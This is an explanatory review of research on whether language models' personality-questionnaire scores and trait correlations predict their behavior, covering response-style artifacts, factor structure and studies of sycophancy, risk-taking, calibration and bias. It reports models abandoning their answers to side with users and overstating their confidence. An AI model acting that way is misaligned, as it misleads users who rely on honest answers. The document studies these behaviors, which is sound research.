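# Do Correlations Between Language Models' Questionnaire Traits Predict Correlations in Their Behavior?

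## What would it mean for trait correlations to predict behavior?

Psychologists built personality questionnaires to describe people, but researchers have recently also given them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many models answer fairly consistently, and their scores on different traits correlate, sometimes in the way people's do. It is less clear whether the same patterns appear in a model's behavior when it plays a game, advises a user or answers a factual question.

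Suppose a developer finds an assistant too curt and wants to make it more agreeable. Before releasing the change, the developer wants to know whether it will also make the assistant less honest, for example by dropping a correct answer as soon as a user objects, or less willing to take risks when it manages a budget. Testing for every side effect is slow and expensive, while a questionnaire takes minutes. If agreeableness and honesty are correlated in the model's questionnaire answers, the developer might conclude that changing one will also change the other.

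That inference can fail at the first step. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) instructed models to answer as an agreeable character, then measured their questionnaire scores and their sycophancy, meaning how readily a model gives up its own answer to side with a user. Based on human studies, they expected both to change. Self-reported agreeableness rose strongly (a regression coefficient of 3.95), while sycophancy hardly changed (0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero). A developer who checked only the questionnaire would have concluded that the instruction worked. The experiment covers only one way of changing a model and one test of sycophancy, so it leaves most of the question open.

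### From questionnaire answers to correlations

Most personality questionnaires use a Likert scale. The respondent reads a short statement and picks a number, commonly from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement, and the trait score is the average over several statements. Some items describe the opposite of the trait, so researchers reverse those answers before averaging. *Trait agreeableness moderates the relationship between induced state agreeableness and feeling states* asked people how friendly, compassionate, unselfish and rude they had been in the past hour, and reversed "rude". On a scale of 1 to 5, reversing means subtracting the answer from 6. Someone who answers 4, 5, 4 and 2 is scored as 4, 5, 4 and 4, for an average agreeableness of 4.25.

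The Big Five is the standard model of human personality and the usual choice in research on language models. Its traits are openness (imagination, a taste for art and variety), conscientiousness (order, duty, self-discipline), extraversion (sociability, assertiveness, energy), agreeableness (trust, warmth, altruism) and neuroticism (anxiety, anger, low mood). One common questionnaire, the BFI-2, has 60 items, and each trait score is the average of 12, as *Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts* describes. To score a model, a researcher puts each item into a prompt and asks for a number. Han and colleagues, who used an older version of the questionnaire, did this 27 times per item. They combined three system prompts (instructions given before a conversation) with three temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words) and ran each combination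 three times.

A correlation, written *r*, expresses how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook page, explains it with parties. If people with higher sociability scores go to more parties, the correlation is positive; if people with higher shyness scores go to fewer, it is negative; and if it is near zero, the score is no guide to party-going. The formula is

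r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where *x* and *y* are the two scores of each person or model, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A correlation of .30 thus accounts for 9% of it.

When many items correlate, researchers often summarize the pattern with a few factors. A factor, such as agreeableness, is an unobserved dimension that researchers posit to explain why certain items rise and fall together. Each item has a loading, which in the simplest case is its correlation with the factor. If a single factor accounts for everything two items have in common, their correlation equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of .8 and .7 imply a correlation of .56. Finding an agreeableness factor in a model's questionnaire answers does not show what causes it. The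 cause could be a disposition that also drives behavior, or a style of answering, such as a habit of endorsing every flattering statement.

### Behavioral tasks

A behavioral measure scores what a model does rather than how it describes itself. In the Columbia Card Task, which Han and colleagues adapted from psychology, the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad ones lose points, and turning over more cards gives a higher risk-taking score. For a self-report on the same subject, the model would rate the statement "I see myself as someone who is cautious", an example from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026).

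Questionnaire answers and behavior are harder to separate in a language model than in a person, because both are text. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,200 scenarios that each offer two sensible courses of action. In some the model chooses what it would do itself, in others it gives a user one of two kinds of advice, and in others it carries out a task. They compared each model's profile over 20 behavioral patterns between these settings. The profiles from the two kinds of advice correlated at .89 on average, but first-person and task profiles correlated at only .63. So even what a model says it would do in a concrete situation only imperfectly predicts how it will handle a task.

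Liu and colleagues also found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and behavior in the scenarios. This gap does not measure predictive validity, which depends on how well scores and behavior correlate across models. If every model overstated its caution by the same 22.7 points, the correlation would still be perfect, and a developer could subtract the overstatement.

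### Three ways to edit a trait

The easiest edit is a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described character. It doesn't change the model's weights, and it stops working when the developer removes it.

An edit can also act on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. The developer collects pairs of examples, one showing the trait (x⁺) and one showing its opposite (x⁻), and records the activations *h* at a chosen layer for each. The average difference is a steering vector:

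v = (1/M) Σ [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)]

While the model runs, the developer adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at the same layer, so that *h* becomes *h* + *c*·*v*. The coefficient *c* sets how far the activations shift, and a negative *c* shifts them toward the opposite pole. Liu and colleagues built their vectors in this general way from paired traces of the same scenario and tested them on held-out scenarios.

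Further training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. This training can be narrow. Liu and colleagues, for example, examined two versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, one fine-tuned on good medical data and the other on bad. It can also be broad, like the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after that stage and found that self-reported openness and agreeableness were higher afterward and self-reported neuroticism was lower.

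There is no strong reason to expect the same side effects from all three. A prompt that describes an agreeable character is directly relevant to questionnaire items about being agreeable, and might change little else. Training on thousands of warm replies could alter behavior that no questionnaire item mentions. So even if a forecast holds for persona prompts, applying it to fine-tuning requires separate evidence.

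### Three claims that need separate evidence

The hope that questionnaire correlations can guide an edit rests on three claims, which discussions of model personality often run together.

1. A trait score predicts the matching behavior. Models, or settings of one model, that report more agreeableness also give way to users more often.
2. Correlations among traits match correlations among behaviors. If agreeableness and honesty scores correlate at .50 on the questionnaire, then giving way to users and answering honestly correlate at about .50 in tasks.
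3. Those correlations forecast spillover. When a developer raises agreeableness, honesty changes in the direction, and roughly by the amount, that the questionnaire correlation suggests.

Trait scores can predict behavior even when correlations between traits don't match correlations between behaviors. Suppose agreeableness correlates at .40 with giving way to users, and self-reported honesty correlates at .40 with honest answers. Each trait then accounts for 16% of the variation in the corresponding behavior. Other factors account for the remaining 84%, and they can raise or lower the correlation between the two behaviors, however the traits correlate. The weaker the link between each trait and its behavior, the less the correlation between the traits constrains the correlation between the behaviors.

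Correlations between questionnaire traits can also match correlations between behaviors when the questionnaire doesn't predict how individual models behave. Suppose that across twenty models, agreeableness and honesty scores rise together because some companies train more heavily on polite self-descriptions than others. In tasks, cooperation and honest answering also rise together, but because larger models do better at both. Both correlations could be .50 even if a model's rank on the questionnaire were unrelated to its rank in the tasks. The correlation tables would then agree, but the questionnaire would be useless for picking the more honest model.

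Even if trait scores predict behavior and the correlations between traits match those between behaviors, changing one trait may not spill over to another, because a correlation can come from a common cause. For example, heavy assistant training might raise both agreeableness and honesty, making them correlate across models in both self-reports and tasks. A persona prompt that asks for warmth does not repeat that training, so it could raise agreeableness but leave honesty unchanged or lower it.

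Spillover from an edit could also match the questionnaire correlations in models whose ordinary scores don't predict behavior. If every assistant on the market scores between 4.5 and 4.7 on agreeableness, the scores vary too little to show a correlation with behavior. A steering vector can push a model well outside that range, and other behaviors might then shift as the questionnaire correlations would predict. A study of unedited models could not detect this, which is one reason to test edits directly.

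### Between models and within one model

A correlation also depends on whether we compare different models or the same model under different settings, and the two correlations can have opposite signs. A between-model correlation uses one score per model and measures whether models that report more of a trait also show more of a behavior. A within-model correlation uses scores from a single model under many settings, such as different prompts or temperatures, and measures whether the behavior increases in the settings where the self-report does.

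The invented figures below show agreeableness scores for three models, each in three settings, and the percentage of answers the model changed to suit a user.

| Model | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8; 24% | 3.0; 20% | 3.2; 16% | 3.0; 20% |
| B | 3.3; 34% | 3.5; 30% | 3.7; 26% | 3.5; 30% |
| C | 3.8; 44% | 4.0; 40% | 4.2; 36% | 4.0; 40% |

Agreeableness and the share of changed answers correlate at +1 across the three models' averages but at −1 within each model. Pooling all nine observations gives +.72, which hides the reversal. If the developer of model B writes a prompt that raises its agreeableness from 3.5 to 3.7, the between-model pattern implies that the share of changed answers will rise to 34%, while the within-model pattern implies that it will fall to 26%.

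A customer choosing among finished models needs the between-model figure. A developer editing one model is closer to the within-model case, but deliberately changing a trait differs from ordinary variation across temperatures and prompts. A regression can separate the two relationships by using two predictors, each model's average score and the deviation of its score in each setting from that average. In the example, the slope is +20 percentage points per scale point for the average and −20 for the deviation.

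Much of the evidence on language models comes from variation within a single model. Han and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model and task. Kocielnik and colleagues computed each correlation from about 54 observations of one model at different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts, and used the same kind of regression as a check. In such designs, a weak correlation may mean only that changing the settings barely changed the model's answers. Two models could still differ in a lasting way that both the questionnaire and the task measure.

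### How well traits predict behavior in people

People's questionnaire answers correlate only weakly with their behavior, so there is little reason to expect a correlation near 1 from a language model. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) compiles results on self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. In each field, psychologists had used both questionnaires and tasks to measure what they took to be one construct, and the average correlations between the two ranged from 0 to .20.

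Part of the reason is unreliable measurement. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between individuals rather than error. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With a true correlation of .50, a questionnaire reliability of .80 and a task reliability of .40, the observed correlation is about .28. Many laboratory tasks have low reliability by design. In the Stroop task, for instance, people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. Nearly everyone slows down, so the experiment gives dependable results but is a poor way to tell people apart.

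Low reliability is only part of the explanation, since Dang and colleagues note that correcting for it does not always raise the correlation. Tasks tend to measure a person's best effort in an unusual, tightly structured situation, whereas people answer questionnaires about how they typically behave in everyday life. For example, people high in psychopathy and similar traits report little empathy but do no worse than others on reliable tests of it.

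*Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* reports that questionnaires predicted behavior and school outcomes better than a behavioral task did in French schools serving low-income families. So when a model's self-report and its task score disagree, there is some reason to doubt the task as well as the self-report.

The classic estimate of the correlation between broad traits and single behaviors comes from the psychologist Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* set off a long dispute over whether traits matter at all. Mischel coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for the correlations of .20 to .30 that researchers found whenever they compared a questionnaire with anything other than another questionnaire (quoted in Funder, 2009, *Persons, behaviors and situations*). Richard Nisbett later raised the upper limit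 to .40. Kocielnik and colleagues put the correlation lower, at about .20, and contrast it with roughly .47 for questions about a person's intention to perform one specific act.

Funder considers the person-situation debate settled, largely in favor of traits. Correlations of .30 to .40 between traits and behavior are about as large as the effects in some famous experiments on the power of situations, and they make yes-or-no predictions right 65 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, traits are weak predictors of what someone does at a given moment but very good predictors of how that person typically acts over long stretches.

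People sometimes cite life outcomes as another case where traits predict better, though this claim needs care. *The Power of Personality* (Roberts, Kuncel and colleagues, 2007) reviewed studies that measured personality and then followed people for years, often decades. The table gives the average effect sizes from that review, without signs.

| Outcome | Personality traits | Socioeconomic status | IQ |
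|---|---|---|---|
| Death during the study (correlation) | .04 to .09 | .02 | .06 |
| Divorce (correlation) | .13 to .18 | .05 | too few studies |
| Success at work (regression weight) | .23 | .09 to .14 | .27 |

These correlations are no larger than those for single acts in a laboratory, and the ones for mortality are much smaller. Traits are still useful here because they predict important outcomes, and do so about as well as social class and intelligence, which few people dismiss. Roberts and colleagues point out that taking aspirin has a correlation of only about .03 with avoiding heart attacks, but in one study it meant 85 fewer heart attacks.

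By human standards, a correlation of .20 between a language model's score on a broad trait and a single behavior would be ordinary, and .40 would be strong. But a correlation of .20 would mean little to a developer, because even if it were entirely causal, raising agreeableness by one standard deviation would change the behavior by only a fifth of a standard deviation.

Most of the human figures describe differences between people, so they are most comparable to between-model correlations, but many experiments on language models report within-model ones. The distinction can matter in people too. Dang and colleagues describe a study in which changes in a person's performance on an impulse-control task predicted how much they snacked in the next hour, but people who did better at the task overall did not snack less.

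The other complication is sample size. With twelve models, a between-model correlation has to exceed about .58 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 54 settings of one model, the threshold is about .27, but that assumes the settings are independent, which is doubtful when they all share the same weights. A nonsignificant correlation between a trait and a behavior across twelve models is therefore consistent both with no link and with a link as strong as the one in people.

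## Which traits go together in language models' questionnaire answers?

Trait scores correlate in language models, and after assistant training the correlations look fairly similar to those in people. Han and colleagues looked for these correlations in six small open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, comparing each model before assistant training (base models) and after it (tuned models). Each model answered the Big Five questionnaire and one on self-regulation, the capacity to control impulses and pursue goals.

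Han and colleagues then ran a regression predicting self-regulation from the Big Five scores, once for the base models and once for the tuned ones. A positive coefficient means self-regulation scores rise with the trait. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Trait | Direction in human studies | Tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | positive | 15.2 (11.6 to 18.9) | no reliable link |
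| Conscientiousness | positive | 12.3 (9.2 to 15.4) | 7.6 (3.8 to 11.4) |
| Extraversion | mixed | 23.3 (19.1 to 27.6) | no reliable link |
| Agreeableness | positive | 11.4 (8.7 to 14.0) | 6.6 (2.7 to 10.5) |
| Neuroticism | negative | −16.3 (−20.3 to −12.2) | no reliable link |

In people, conscientiousness involves persistence and planning, which are close to self-regulation by definition, while anxiety and unstable moods interfere with self-regulation. The tuned models matched the direction of the human correlations for all four traits on which human studies agree, while the base models did so for only two. Tuning also cut the variability of the answers by about 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation. Assistant training seemed to have turned scattered answers into a coherent personality. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* similarly reports that models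 reproduce the correlations between human questionnaires but exaggerate them, and that a matching structure appears in the activations of large tuned models but not of base models.

The tuned models match the pattern in people less closely than the signs of the coefficients suggest. Extraversion has the largest coefficient in these models, but its link to self-regulation in people is unclear. The regression also pools repeated answers from only six models per group, so it mixes differences between models with variation within each model, and the intervals are probably too narrow. The size of the coefficients means little, since values above 10 make sense only on the self-regulation questionnaire's raw point scale.

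The five signs could also have a simpler explanation. Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and self-regulation are flattering to report, and neuroticism is not, so the same signs would appear if answers differed only in how strongly they leaned toward the flattering option.

### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

A much larger study suggests that something this general affects the answers. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questionnaires covered subjects including personality, empathy, anxiety, moral values, political attitudes and well-being. Each request contained one item, and the main prompt did not specify whether to answer as an AI or as a person.

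The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, a weighted sum of its items, with weights taken from the main dimension on which the models differed. They standardized these scores, which gave a table of 50 models by 45 questionnaires, and ran a principal component analysis on it. This method finds the weighted sum of the 45 scores that varies most across models:

Π = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w₄₅S₄₅, where the squared weights add up to 1

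Here *S* is a model's score on a questionnaire and Π is its score on the first component. Each component after the first is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while staying uncorrelated with the earlier components.

The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. If the questionnaires had nothing in common, each component would in principle account for about 2%, although with only 50 models, chance would raise the largest share to roughly 8%. If every pair of questionnaires correlated at about .46, the first component's share would be 47.1%. Of the 45 scores, 32 correlated with the first component at more than .50 in absolute value. The correlation was .95 for an empathy questionnaire and .93 for the HEXACO, a six-trait personality questionnaire.

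These figures describe summaries of whole questionnaires, not individual traits. The analysis reduces a Big Five questionnaire to one number, so it can't show how agreeableness correlates with conscientiousness. The first step also makes a shared dimension more likely to appear, because it keeps only the main dimension of each questionnaire. That would preserve the effect of a habit that influences answers on every questionnaire but discard finer differences between traits.

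To find out what the component meant, Plisiecki and colleagues examined which items were associated with it. Three psychology students rated 300 items on six properties without seeing any model's answers, and 289 had enough data to analyze. Models that scored high on the component agreed more readily with items about inner experience, such as feelings and sensations (standardized coefficient .23), and less readily with items that would make a person look good (−.41). The other four properties had no reliable effect once all six were in the regression.

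A second piece of evidence came from asking the models to answer as a typical human would. The models then disagreed less, and the variance of their answers to a typical item fell by about 61%. The researchers built a score from each model's original answers, giving more weight to items on which disagreement had shrunk most, and it correlated at .86 with the component. Some of that correlation arises because both scores use the same original answers. Still, the result fits the idea that the models differed partly in how far they answered as if they had human experiences.

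Plisiecki and colleagues therefore interpret the component, which they call the Pinocchio dimension, as a mixture of willingness to claim an inner life and a tendency to give socially desirable answers. They don't treat high scores as evidence that a model has experiences. They also present this interpretation as partial, because the six ratings together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component. The item with the strongest positive correlation is about rarely changing one's mind, which has little to do with inner life or social desirability.

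The dimension does not simply separate one company's models from another's, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54 on a range from about −10 to 8. It did not depend on the vague prompt either. When the researchers told models to answer as themselves, using whatever in their own functioning was analogous to the human experience, the first component still accounted for 41.3% of the variance.

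### The human factors do not reappear

If models' traits were organized like people's, their answers to individual items should also group as people's do. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested this by giving the BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. A single model's answers vary too little for a factor analysis, so they added 100 short persona descriptions to the prompts and treated the results as answers from 100 respondents.

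In human data, the 60 items form five blocks. Each item loads on its own trait and barely on the others, and reversed items load with the opposite sign. None of the three models produced these blocks under any prompt setup. Only GPT-4 separated ordinary items from reversed ones, and only to a limited extent.

Sühr and colleagues also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which measures how well a preset assignment of items to factors reproduces the observed correlations. On a common index of fit, where .95 or more is acceptable, the five-factor structure reached at best .58 for GPT-4, .36 for GPT-3.5 and .32 for Llama 2. Human answers to a similar questionnaire also fell short of that threshold, at .71.

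The same data would have passed a more common check, Cronbach's alpha, which rises as the items of a scale correlate more strongly with one another. Alpha was .92 for GPT-4 and .94 for Llama 2, well above the usual minimum of .70. But items can correlate strongly without measuring the trait the scale is named for, so a high alpha does not show that the five-factor model fits the models' answers.

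Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, reached a similar result without personas. They collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models, varying only the temperature, and compared them with answers from 365 people in the UK. The questionnaires were a 60-item HEXACO and one measuring "dark" traits, such as psychopathy and entitlement.

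The planned six-factor structure fitted the human HEXACO answers only moderately. For GPT-3.5 it produced correlations between factors larger than 1, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 the calculation did not reach a solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers to some items every time, so the analysis could not be run. When the factors were instead derived from the data, the human factors were mostly recognizable, but in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items. Those items come from different traits and share mainly the direction of their wording.

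Correlations between trait totals could easily have hidden this. Honesty-humility, a HEXACO trait, should correlate negatively with psychopathy, and in people the correlation was −.57. In GPT-4 it was −.24, which a researcher looking only at totals might have taken as support for the questionnaire. In GPT-3.5 it was +.41, so sets of answers that reported more honesty also reported more psychopathy. GPT-3.5's correlations between honesty-humility and all four dark traits were nearly identical, between .40 and .41, which suggests that the four scales were not measuring four different things.

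Han and colleagues' regression used trait totals, which can correlate in the expected direction even when the individual items don't form the expected traits. This helps to reconcile the human-looking pattern in their tuned models with the failures. The failures come from early models, though, and GPT-4 did somewhat better than its predecessors. Both studies also varied the settings of one model at a time, so their results don't rule out a clearer structure in the differences between models.

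Some researchers, including Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, argue that AI systems need their own tests. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items for language models and found five factors, including deference, guardedness and verbosity, that bear little resemblance to the Big Five.

### How a way of answering makes traits correlate

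The factor of reverse-scored items suggests that the models tend to choose high or low numbers regardless of an item's content. Sühr and colleagues measured this tendency with a separate 50-item questionnaire. After reversing the scores on the reverse-scored items as usual, they subtracted the average for those items from the average for the ordinary ones. The difference should be near 0, as it was on average among a million people who had taken the test online. A program that always agreed would score 4. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5.

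Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, checked whether this habit also explains why models differ from one another. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 tuned models and compared the results with those of nearly 21,000 people. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should tend to disagree with "I keep my cool". Among people, average agreement with the worried neuroticism items correlated at −.82 with average agreement with the calm ones. Among models, the correlation was +.68, so models that agreed more with the worried items also tended to agree more with the calm ones. All five traits showed the same reversal.

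Meyer and colleagues describe an answer *x* with a simple equation:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here, *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's true trait level, *k* is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones, *b* is the respondent's habit of choosing high or low numbers, and ε is noise. This habit accounted for an estimated 81 to 90% of the variation between models, depending on the trait, compared with 9 to 16% among people.

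The equation shows how unrelated traits come to correlate. After the usual reversal, an ordinary item contributes θ + *b* to the trait score and a reversed item θ − *b*. If a share *p* of a scale's items is reversed, the score is, apart from noise:

θ + (1 − 2p)b

*b* cancels out of a scale's score when half the items are reversed. If fewer are reversed, some of *b* stays in that score and in the score of every other scale built the same way. Suppose two traits are unrelated across models, *b* is the same for both scales and makes up 85% of the variation, and a quarter of the items on each scale are reversed. The two scores will then correlate at about .59. If three quarters of the items on one scale are reversed instead, the correlation becomes −.59, although the models have not changed.

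Yes-saying cannot explain all of the correlations between traits. On a scale where most items describe anxiety, it would raise neuroticism along with the other traits, but in Han and colleagues' tuned models neuroticism went down as self-regulation went up. A preference for flattering answers explains this pattern better, and reversing items does not remove that preference's effect. Disagreeing with "is sometimes rude" is the flattering response, and it raises the agreeableness score after the item is reversed. Meyer and colleagues' panel also included many small models, five of which gave the same number to every item. Leaving those out did not change the direction of the result, but the ten proprietary models showed less yes-saying, so it may explain less of the correlation in the strongest current systems.

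Either habit can produce a correlation between two traits even when the corresponding behaviors are unrelated, which could mislead a developer. If training a model to give warmer replies also makes it choose higher numbers, its agreeableness and honesty scores may both rise on questionnaires with few reversed items. The developer would then see a side effect on honesty that exists only in the questionnaire scores.

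An answering habit could still carry over into behavior. A model that agrees with most statements about itself might also agree with most users, and the shared component would then help predict sycophancy even though it measures none of the intended traits. Meyer and colleagues doubt that the habit is just sycophancy, because some models lean toward low numbers.

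## Do Big Five scores predict risk-taking, honesty, sycophancy and bias?

The main experiment on this question found no link that a developer could rely on. In the second part of *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues gave twelve tuned models the Big Five and self-regulation questionnaires, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a behavior were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction that human studies suggest.

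The models date from 2024 and 2025 and range from small open ones to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. None was a reasoning model, the kind that writes out a long chain of thought before answering. A 2026 version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML draws the same conclusions. Its summary gives a total of 18 models, which matches these twelve plus the six base models from the first experiment.

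### Four tasks, five scores

Han and colleagues measured risk-taking with the Columbia Card Task. The prompt gives the number of good and bad cards among the 32 and the value of each kind. The first bad card ends the game. The score is the number of cards the model selects to turn over.

The bias task imitates the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words with social groups. Han and colleagues instead gave the model a list of words, such as "peace", "violence", "gentle" and "hostile", and told it to write "Black" or "White" after each one. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means the model showed no preference.

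The honesty task produces two scores. The model answers a question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The first score, which Han and colleagues call epistemic honesty, compares confidence with accuracy. A model that averages 8 out of 10 in confidence but gets 60% of answers right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A second prompt then shows the model the same question with its own answer and asks for another confidence rating. The second score, self-reflective honesty, depends on how well the two ratings agree.

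The sycophancy task follows Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, in which some people misjudged the length of a line because everyone else in the room had done so. The model first answers yes or no to a moral dilemma. In a second prompt, the user repeats the dilemma, says they would give the opposite answer because it seems more ethical, and asks again. The score is the percentage of dilemmas on which the model changes its answer.

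### From answers to a count of signs

Suppose a model faces 50 dilemmas under one combination of system prompt and temperature and changes its answer on 15 of them. Its sycophancy score in that setting is 30%, and its agreeableness score is 4.2. In a second setting, it changes 17 answers, or 34%, and its agreeableness score is 4.4. Sycophancy rises by 4 percentage points while agreeableness rises by 0.2, so the slope is 20 percentage points per point of agreeableness.

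Han and colleagues estimated such slopes from all of a model's settings, using mixed-effects regressions, which give each group of related observations, such as runs that share a prompt, its own baseline. They repeated the analysis for every model, task and trait, counting self-regulation as a sixth trait.

Han and colleagues' main measure uses only the sign of each slope. Human studies link agreeableness to more sycophancy, so the positive slope in the example counts as a match, and a slope of 0.1 would count just as much. Six traits and five scores make 30 pairs, but two have no clear direction in people (neuroticism with risk-taking, and conscientiousness with sycophancy), which leaves 28 signs per model. If the signs were random, half would match on average, so they treat 50% as chance.

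### How often the signs matched

The table gives the results for each trait across the twelve models. The last column covers only the significant associations.

| Trait | Signs matching human studies | Associations that were significant | Significant ones matching human studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 50% | 32% | 42% |
| Conscientiousness | 52% | 27% | 50% |
| Extraversion | 58% | 20% | 55% |
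| Agreeableness | 62% | 27% | 75% |
| Neuroticism | 45% | 18% | 30% |
| Self-regulation | 55% | 20% | 58% |

The percentages imply that about 180 of 332 signs matched, or 54%. Agreeableness had the best match, with about 12 of its 16 significant associations in the same direction as in humans. But with six traits, chance alone would produce at least one result that good about a fifth of the time.

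The small and medium-sized models matched close to 50% of the 28 signs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched 18 (64%), GPT-4o 19 (68%) and Qwen3-235B 23 (82%). If each sign were a coin toss, a given model would match 19 or more about 4% of the time, and at least one of twelve models would do so about 40% of the time. Chance could therefore explain GPT-4o's score. A given model would match 23 or more only about once in 2,200 tries, so Qwen3-235B's score is hard to attribute to chance.

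However, the signs are not independent. If openness and agreeableness rise and fall together across a model's settings, their slopes on any one task will tend to have the same sign. Han and colleagues partly accounted for this by resampling whole traits or whole tasks and reporting the more cautious interval. Only Qwen3-235B's interval remained above 50%.

### Predicting behavior without matching people

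A questionnaire can predict a model's behavior even if the correlation is the opposite of the one found in humans. If more agreeable answers always went with less sycophancy, a developer could still use the answers to predict sycophancy. But this result would count as a failure if we scored the questionnaire by how often it matches human studies.

By the same back-calculation, about 85 of the 355 associations were significant, while chance alone would produce about 18 at the usual 5% threshold. This suggests that some of the associations are real, but they were too inconsistent to use for prediction, as the sycophancy results show. The sycophancy coefficients come from regressions that pool several models, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

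| Trait | Direction in human studies | All twelve models | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | negative | −4.70* | −4.34 | −1.80 |
| Conscientiousness | unclear | −6.42* | −9.54* | −1.16 |
| Extraversion | positive | 1.13 | 1.35 | −0.24 |
| Agreeableness | positive | 0.91 | −10.46* | 6.61* |
| Neuroticism | positive | −5.41* | −6.55* | 2.64 |
| Self-regulation | positive | −0.04 | −0.13 | 0.00 |

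Higher agreeableness goes with less sycophancy in the smaller models and more in the larger ones, so a developer who applied the pattern from small models to a large one would make the wrong prediction. Both associations are significant, but agreeableness seems unrelated to sycophancy when all twelve models are pooled.

The other tasks provide little more evidence that traits predict behavior. No trait significantly predicted risk-taking across all twelve models. In the larger models, higher conscientiousness was associated with turning over more cards, the reverse of the human pattern, but this fell just short of significance. Higher self-regulation was significantly associated with more consistent confidence ratings in the smaller models and less consistent ones in the larger models. The clearest pattern was in the four Qwen models, where all six traits were related to the consistency of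 confidence ratings in the same direction as in humans, although only the relationship with self-regulation was clearly significant.

Temperature could produce associations of this kind even if the traits had no effect on behavior. A model that usually scores 4.6 on agreeableness might score 4.4 at a higher temperature, because some of its answers stray toward the middle of the scale. The same randomness would make it change more of its yes-or-no answers in the sycophancy task. Agreeableness would then appear to reduce sycophancy, although temperature caused both changes. In a model that usually scores below the middle of the scale, agreeableness would appear to increase sycophancy. How much this affected the results depends on how fully the regressions separated temperature from the traits.

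### How much did the traits vary?

A more basic weakness of the design is that the settings within each model differed only in temperature, random seed and system prompt. The three system prompts were an empty prompt, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". Nothing in these prompts would lead a model to describe itself as more or less agreeable. Tuning also makes questionnaire answers less variable, and Han and colleagues flag some results where a trait varied too little to analyze. The percentages for neuroticism add up only if one of the twelve models was left out entirely.

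A narrow range of trait scores weakens a correlation even when the trait affects behavior as strongly as it does in people. If *r* is the correlation over the full range and *u* is the trait's standard deviation in the experiment divided by its standard deviation over that range, the expected correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

provided that the other causes of the behavior vary as before. Suppose the full correlation is .20, as it often is in people. With 27 independent settings that differed as much as people do, the slope would have the right sign about 84% of the time. If the settings moved the trait only a fifth as much, the correlation would shrink to .04 and the sign would be right only 58% of the time. That is hard to distinguish from the 54% in the experiment.

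So the sign count cannot rule out a link as strong as the human one. But human-like links weakened by the narrow range cannot explain all the results. Correlations of .04 would rarely reach significance with 27 settings, yet about a quarter of the associations were significant, and nearly half of those had the wrong sign.

So far, experiments that deliberately shift a trait further have not established a link to behavior either. Han and colleagues' persona prompts barely affected sycophancy. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that steering vectors built from trait descriptions changed models' self-reports but not how they played the Columbia Card Task.

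### What the tasks measure

Each task also picks up things other than the disposition in its name. The card task tells the model to maximize its points, and that problem has a correct answer. Imagine 30 good cards worth 10 points each and two bad ones that cost 100. After *k* good cards, the expected gain from turning one more is

[10(30 − k) − 200] / (32 − k)

This is positive up to the tenth card, zero for the eleventh and negative after that. A model may answer 10 because it did the arithmetic correctly, or 20 because it made a mistake, so neither answer is much evidence of its taste for risk. There is no obvious reason why self-reported extraversion should predict either answer.

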